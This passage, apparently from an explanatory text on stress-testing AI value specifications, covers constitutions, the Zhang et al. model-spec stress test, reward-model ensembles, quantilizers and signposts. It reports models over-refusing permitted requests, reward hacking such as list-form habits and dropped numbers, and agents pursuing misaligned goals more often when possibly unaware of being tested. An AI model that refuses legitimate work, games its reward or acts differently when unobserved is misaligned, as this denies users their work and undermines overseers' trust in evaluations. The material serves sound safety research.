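| 5, 3, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5, 3, 1.5, 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The score is a margin for measurement errors. If the distance sensor is always accurate to within 0.5 metres, the first run certainly obeyed the rule. With a score of 0.1, an error of 0.2 metres could hide a violation. The lowest score across many runs also shows how far a developer can tighten the limits before some run fails.

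A similar score works for deadlines. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design that finished fetching ingredients before dealing with a fall. A verification tool found a run in which the system called for help after 5 minutes, missing the 4-minute deadline, so its score is −1 minute.

Rules that combine metres and minutes need a common scale, as the self-driving car's ethical principles did, and the lowest score depends on which scale is chosen. The method also needs a measurable quantity, so if the rule depends on whether the woman agreed, the score can't show how close she came to refusing.

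### Constitutions and their readers

A written constitution affects behaviour only through its readers, such as the model in training and any other model that grades its answers. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) states that "we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". To apply this sentence, a model must assume something about which mistakes people could recover from.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that changing the interpretive strategy can substantially alter a model's behaviour even when the rule and the scenario stay the same. Adding detail to the rules doesn't fully solve this problem. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had models label conversations as harmful or harmless using a detailed constitution, and three frontier models still disagreed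 191 times. One cause was a clause specifying how cautious to be, because two models could both read "high" and still apply different thresholds.

The same study found that smaller models tended to miss exceptions. When GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, it was stricter in 93% of cases, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. A rule with an exception may therefore work in tests with a large model but fail when a developer switches to a smaller one.

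### Stress-testing specifications with conflicting values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear passages in model specs by finding requests that different models handle differently. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations, such as "business optimization" and "moral instruction", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair, along with two versions in which the user already leaned towards one value or the other. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests, including about 300,000 that were clearly different from one another.

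Twelve models answered the requests: five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, one from Google and one from xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers matched each answer to this scale. They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and taking the larger figure. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which the models would reach if half scored 2 and half scored 5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

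Zhang and colleagues then checked the OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the full specification and labelled every answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges labelled it either non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
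|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. The researchers argue that such failures suggest a problem in the text of the specification, because if five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies.

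Some of the failures fit this explanation. The specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid certain risks. When a request could serve either research or harm, refusing it can break the first principle and answering it can break the second.

The judges' disagreement limits how reliable the percentages are. On average, pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of 5,000 answers. Given how often each judge flagged answers, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. Their agreement was therefore 20 percentage points above chance out of a possible 48, which gives the reported kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result also depends heavily on another premise, the method of combining the judges' verdicts. If a flag from any one judge is enough for a failure, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%.

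The judges' reasons for disagreeing can help identify passages to rewrite. One user asked an OpenAI model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini approved of the refusal because the specification lets a model push back, as a conscientious employee would, against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude objected because the specification allows users to transform text they provide. Adding a sentence to the specification about which principle takes priority would settle the case.

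### What disagreement can reveal about the text

Disagreement between models from different companies is weak evidence about any one specification, because the models differ in training data, training methods and specifications. Even models from the same company can disagree for reasons unrelated to their specification. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology requests that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology, because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus.

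The five OpenAI models are a better comparison because they share a specification. Their failures also cluster. If each model failed independently at the rate implied by the last row of the table, all five would fail together in about 0.2% of cases, but they do so in 5.1%. The cause must be something the five have in common, which could be a flaw in the specification, similar training, or a judge that misreads the same passage every time.

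Agreement among models doesn't show that the text is clear, either. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification states that no topic is off limits. They may all have learned to refuse such requests from another part of their training.

Comparing one model at different stages of training can help separate these causes. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A developer can run the same comparison before and after training a model on a constitution. If the model mishandles a request in the same way at both stages, the constitution did not cause the problem, but it did not fix it either.

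### Tests on newer models and documents

Newer models still differ when values conflict. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 requests each that involved such conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro fully complied with all of them and Claude Opus 4.7 with 35, but Opus asked a clarifying question in 60 others. Whether this counts as a disagreement about values depends on how the tester scores clarifying questions.

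Developers also test their models against their own documents. *SpecEval* proposes that, at a minimum, a model should satisfy its developer's specification when judged by another of that developer's models. *Constitutional Adherence* summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 1,000 synthetic conversations per model on 15 aspects of the constitution. Mythos Preview sometimes gave way under persistent pressure, and it often kept refusing after users explained a legitimate purpose. These tests measure how well a model follows the text, but testers have to change the text to find out how much the results depend on its wording.

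Changing the whole constitution affects some scores more than others. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical dilemmas under four constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed most, while scores for acting in the patient's interest barely moved. Those scores were already near the top of the scale, so the test may have been too easy to detect an improvement.

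Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made a narrower change and retrained the model each time. Their three constitutions had the same five rules but justified them differently. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one based the other rules on American interests. When asked to explain a choice, the models trained with reasons cited those reasons. But the models' behaviour differed little, even after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues cite a study by Li and others in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them. The two studies measured different things, so a developer should not assume that the reasons in a constitution are essential or that they have no effect.

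The wording of a principle can matter more than the reasons given for it. Zhang and colleagues cite C3AI, which found that whether principles were phrased positively or negatively had a significant effect on how well they worked, and that the pattern reversed between base and fine-tuned models. A phrasing that works in a prompt may therefore work poorly in training.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes Anthropic's constitution easier to vary by dividing it into separately scored criteria with adjustable weights. A tester could then find the margin for each weight, as with any other reward. But the division is one reading of the text, so a second team should produce its own set of criteria.

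### Separating wording from chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer proves little. Suppose a model refuses a request in 12 of 20 runs under one wording and 8 of 20 under another. That is a difference of 20 percentage points, but with so few runs, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 30.

The following design is a proposal. The tester keeps the model, the requests and the judge fixed, and compares the original text with:

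- the same text, run again
- several paraphrases that keep the meaning
- the same clauses in different orders
- versions with one principle removed or one priority reversed
- no constitution at all

Che and Wu (2026) used part of this design in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. They reversed a clause that ranked one value above another and kept the request the same. For three pairs of values, the direction of the clause was almost enough to predict the outcome, so the text clearly controlled the outcome for those pairs.

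Before running any tests, the tester should check that the edits have their intended effect. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) had two language models rate each constitution against fixed descriptions of ethical views. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the consequentialist constitution 10 for consequentialism and 1 for deontology, and gave the deontological one 0 and 10. A paraphrase should get the same ratings as the original. People should also read the paraphrases, since a model that misreads the original may misread the paraphrase in the same way.

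Suppose the tester runs 500 requests and gets these invented results:

| Comparison with the original | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|
| Same text, run again | 8% |
| Paraphrase | 11% |
| Clauses reordered | 9% |
| One priority reversed | 35% |

The reversed priority has a large effect, as it should. The paraphrase changes the verdict on three percentage points more of the requests than chance does, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 3.6 points. With 2,000 requests, the uncertainty would fall to about 1.8 points, and the same difference would be good evidence that wording matters. If reversing a priority had changed only 9% of verdicts, the developer would have a more serious problem, because the clause would not be affecting the model's verdicts.

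Running the requests with no constitution shows how much the text adds. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a strong model answered 94.2% of 240 questions about a constitution correctly without seeing the text and 98.3% with it. The model needed the text for only about ten questions, though the paper presents the result as evidence that the constitution determines the answers. A test of wording needs more questions that a reader would often get wrong without the text.

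Prompting is the quickest way to run the comparisons, but a developer who trains models on the constitution should repeat the most important ones by retraining. Each version needs several training runs, because two runs on identical text can produce different models. With only one model per version, the tester can't tell whether a verdict changed because of the new wording or because of random variation between runs, however many requests the models answer.

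## Acting on the results and checking the test itself

A tester who finds a fragile premise, whether a number in a formula or a clause in a constitution, must then decide what to do about it. There is no standard procedure, so the order below is a proposal.

The developer should first address any result that suggests a hard limit could be broken. In the off-switch game, ten mistakes in 100 trial decisions meant that the human's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%. At 18%, harmful actions would go ahead 5.6% of the time, above the reviewer's 5% limit. Until someone fixes this, the developer should restrict deployment, for example to households whose records show fewer mistakes. A restriction is quick to impose and easy to lift, but it withholds the benefits from everyone else and works only if somebody can tell which cases qualify.

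The next option is to learn more about the premise, and regret gives a rough estimate of how much that would help. If the error rate is really 18% and the robot keeps asking, it loses only 0.013 per decision, so the benefit of 300 more trial decisions would take a long time to outweigh the effort of running them. The hard limit is a better reason to run them. If people disagree about values, more data may not help at all.

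The developer can also look for a policy that does acceptably across the whole range. The checklist described earlier halves the human's errors and adds 0.02 to the cost of asking. With it, the robot keeps asking until her unaided error rate reaches about 29%, instead of 16.5%. The halving is a new assumption, but it doesn't have to hold exactly. Even at an unaided error rate of 18%, the checklist has to prevent only about a fifth of her mistakes for asking to be the better choice. Policies like this usually give up some value in the best case, and here the checklist lowers the value of asking if her unaided error rate is below 4.5%.

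When nobody can measure a premise, it makes sense to rewrite the specification so that it no longer depends on the premise. For example, the rule "wake her if the pill box is still full at eleven" doesn't require an estimate of how often the woman forgets her pills. But the rule requires a working sensor, and it would wake her even if her doctor had cancelled the dose, so the new specification needs its own test.

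Limiting optimisation doesn't require knowing which premise is wrong, but it loses value whenever the reward was right. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves its result for rewards that judge only outcomes. Under its conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe because the danger comes from competence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for tuning how hard a system optimises, so the limit doesn't have to be guessed.

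Disputes about values should go to people with the authority to settle them. The system then depends on how reliable those people are and how many cases they can handle. AI judges often make the same mistakes as each other, which weakens the case for using a panel of them instead.

### Reward-model ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. If the models score an answer differently, at least one of them is wrong, and pessimistic scoring lowers that answer's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Taking the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer.

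Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

pessimistic score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E averages over the members' scores r, and β sets the level of caution. A very large β gives the average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

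Suppose eight of ten models score a suspicious answer at 1, the other two score it at −1, and all ten score a safe answer at 0.3.

| β | Suspicious answer, full formula | Suspicious answer, variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.18 |

Under the full formula, the system switches to the safe answer once β falls below about 1.35, so the level of caution is another premise to vary. In the last row, the variance rule gives a lower score than any of the ten models did. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the rule for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the distribution's finer shape.

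Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles the models were pretrained separately, and in others they differed only in the final training on human preferences. The ensembles and a single reward model were each used to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 90% of the time for ensembles with separate pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the single model. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them.

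Some errors remained because every model in the ensemble made them. An assistant trained against an ensemble put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and systems trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Pessimistic scoring can't penalise these habits because the models don't disagree about them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem with a group of evaluators, whose combined reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell.

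### How much agreement is worth

If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for language models.

| Panel | Judges | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
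| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size provides at most about 2.6 effective votes. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

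More effective votes don't guarantee better decisions, though. The three frontier judges had a majority-vote accuracy of 93.3%, while the mixed panel of eleven had 91.5%. (The introduction by Hossain and colleagues credits the mixed panel with the highest accuracy, which their own results on this data set contradict.)

A developer also cannot detect errors that all the judges share by studying their scores, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Their argument is that if every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases. They suggest using two such measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because the noise in a single measure would look like an error that all the judges share.

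For a value specification, it makes sense to vary the ensemble members' premises, such as their model of human choice, as well as their random seeds. Disagreement among the members would then show where the disputed premises matter. Taking the lowest score would also let any single version veto an option, so the developer should include only versions that deserve that power.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the developer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would ordinarily do in the situation. The agent ranks these actions by its reward function and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

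If the trusted distribution gives an action probability D, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most D/q. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of quantilizing ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the base level. The developer doesn't have to know what the harm is, so the bound covers harms nobody thought to include in the reward.

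*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example that can show the effect of q. A system has three possible outputs and a flawed reward:

| Output | Trusted probability | Reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximiser always picks the trick. A quantilizer gets these results:

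| q | Chance of the trick | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate q does better than either extreme, but at 0.05 the agent already does worse than plain imitation.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee holds. The trusted behaviour must be adequate, and the reward must not underrate actions by more than a known amount, though it may overrate them. The forum post *When to use quantilization* defends the first condition by noting that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the reward can underrate actions without limit, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

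Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Full optimisers exploited the flawed reward in all three, and quantilizers beat them. Quantilizers clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

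The bound also weakens over repeated choices. An agent that picks from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution of plans. And if one in a thousand actions drawn from the trusted distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose a disastrous action up to 10% of the time.

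### Signposts

Whichever response the developer chooses, the specification will still depend heavily on some premises. In Assumption-Based Planning, as Dewar describes it, planners watch for signposts, which are observable signs that such a premise is failing. Each signpost needs a threshold and an action, both agreed before launch, and a person responsible for taking that action.

With the checklist, the human in the off-switch game should err about 5% of the time, and asking stops being the better choice when the error rate reaches about 14%. The developer could set a signpost at 18 mistakes in the last 200 reviewed decisions. If the error rate is still 5%, the signpost gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 14%, the signpost gives a warning about 98% of the time.

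| Premise | Signpost | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The human rarely makes mistakes | 18 mistakes in 200 reviewed decisions | Add a second reviewer and measure the error rate again |
| About 31% of proposed actions are harmful | The share in the records falls below 25% | Recalculate whether asking is still worthwhile |
| Asking is a minor nuisance | Users start muting requests | Combine requests and measure the cost again |

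A robot that stops asking also stops producing evidence about the human's reliability. The developer should therefore have it keep asking in a random sample of cases. Otherwise, the first signpost will stop working when it is most needed.

### When a test wrongly reports robustness

A test that finds no flips may have been too weak. If the tester had varied the human's error rate only from 5% to 15%, the original robot would have asked every time. A tester who assumed people err mostly when little is at stake, and never tried another error model, would have reported that asking was safe up to an error rate of 26%.

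A test that records only the robot's choice can also miss harm. The original robot keeps asking even when the human lets through enough harmful actions to exceed the 5% limit.

Ten alternatives from one team may amount to far fewer independent ones, as with the judges. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and the second added just 0.11 effective votes. It is unknown whether members of a human team share blind spots to the same degree, but they read the same papers and discuss the same drafts.

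A trained system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *The Specification Trap* cites a finding by Lynch and others that models acting as agents pursued misaligned goals far more often than supervised evaluations had suggested. Either awareness of being tested or greater freedom to act could explain this difference. To separate the two, a tester can run matched tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test, then compare the results with logs from real use.

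### Checking the test

Planting a fragile premise is the most direct check. Someone outside the test team changes a copy of the specification so that it has a known flip, and the team tests it without knowing what changed. The plants should include:

- a number that flips the choice near the edge of its plausible range
- a structural premise, such as a human who approves everything after fifty requests
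- two premises that cause a flip only together
- a premise that causes harm without a flip
- a premise with no effect, to check for false alarms

Even a perfect score is limited evidence that a test works well. A test with only a 55% chance of finding each planted problem would still find five out of five about 5% of the time. If a test finds eight of ten planted problems and 12 real ones, a simple estimate is that there are 15 real problems and three remain. That estimate is probably too low, because somebody was able to think of the planted problems, and the real ones may be harder to find.

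A second team, including someone who dislikes the specification, should choose its own ranges and alternatives before seeing the first team's. The report should show any flip that appears only in the second team's ranges. The developer should also set aside some situations that nobody uses while writing or revising the specification, and test the specification on them once at the end. If the results lead to a revision, the next test needs new situations.

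### Does caution make systems useless?

Planning for the worst case can make a system worthless. Under maximin, the off-switch robot switched itself off, a loss of 0.558 per decision in the base case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) suggests that pessimistic selection can be too conservative when a reward model already underestimates the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score in an ensemble generally did worse than the other rules they tested.

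But caution can improve performance when it applies only to doubtful cases. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. When its prediction for a new answer was poor, they lowered that answer's score. With 512 candidate answers per question, this raised accuracy on school maths problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a reward model trained to be pessimistic worked better without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer can therefore keep worst-case rules for irreversible harms, use regret for the rest, and report how much the caution reduces value.

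### Does every fixed specification eventually fail?

*The Specification Trap* warns that a fixed specification will stop fitting the world as an autonomous system changes it, partly because the words in the specification change meaning. Suppose an assistant must get users' consent before it acts. As users come to trust it, they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval every time, so a signpost that counts refusals would show nothing wrong.

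The paper attributes the failure to "closure", the point when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Regular retests and signposts help only if someone has the authority to change the specification afterwards. They don't fully solve the problem in the consent example, because a signpost measures only what its designers thought to measure. Asking people who don't use the assistant to review a sample of approvals would help. Constant updating is also risky, because an assistant that wins users' trust influences the feedback that would update its values. The paper's argument is a good reason to put an expiry date on test results and to limit autonomy, but a weaker reason to abandon fixed rules. The paper states that it hasn't proved that every closed specification must fail.

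### A one-page report

This template applies the checklist to the off-switch robot. The ranges for m and c, the use restriction, the expiry date and the results of the checks are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | Maximise expected value to the human, one decision at a time |
| Permitted use | Adults who have completed the trial decisions |
| Base case | m = 0.5, s = 1, unaided error rate 10%, c = 0.05; the checklist halves errors and costs 0.02 |
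| Result | Asking beats acting at once by 0.083 |
| Hard limit | Harmful actions go ahead at most 5% of the time; base case 1.5% |
| Ranges | Unaided error rate 5–18% (trial data); m 0.4–0.6 (past records); c 0.03–0.07 (user survey) |
| Single margins | Asking stays best up to an unaided error rate of 29%, m = 0.79 or c = 0.13, and down to s = 0.73 |
| Worst combination | At m = 0.6, an 18% error rate and c = 0.07, acting at once is better by 0.006 |
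| Structural swap | If errors fall mainly on low-stakes actions, asking is still best |
| Not tested | Human and robot having different information; s varied jointly with the other premises |
| Response | Fix the policy as "always ask": it loses at most 0.006 per decision within the ranges, and at most 3.1% of proposals end in harm |
| Signpost | 18 mistakes in 200 reviewed decisions: add a second reviewer and measure again |
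| Checks | The team found four of five planted premises and missed reviewer fatigue, now on the list; the second team widened the range for c |
| Verdict | Robust to the error rate alone; a small loss is possible when several premises are unfavourable |
| Expires | After six months, or after any change to the interface or the users |
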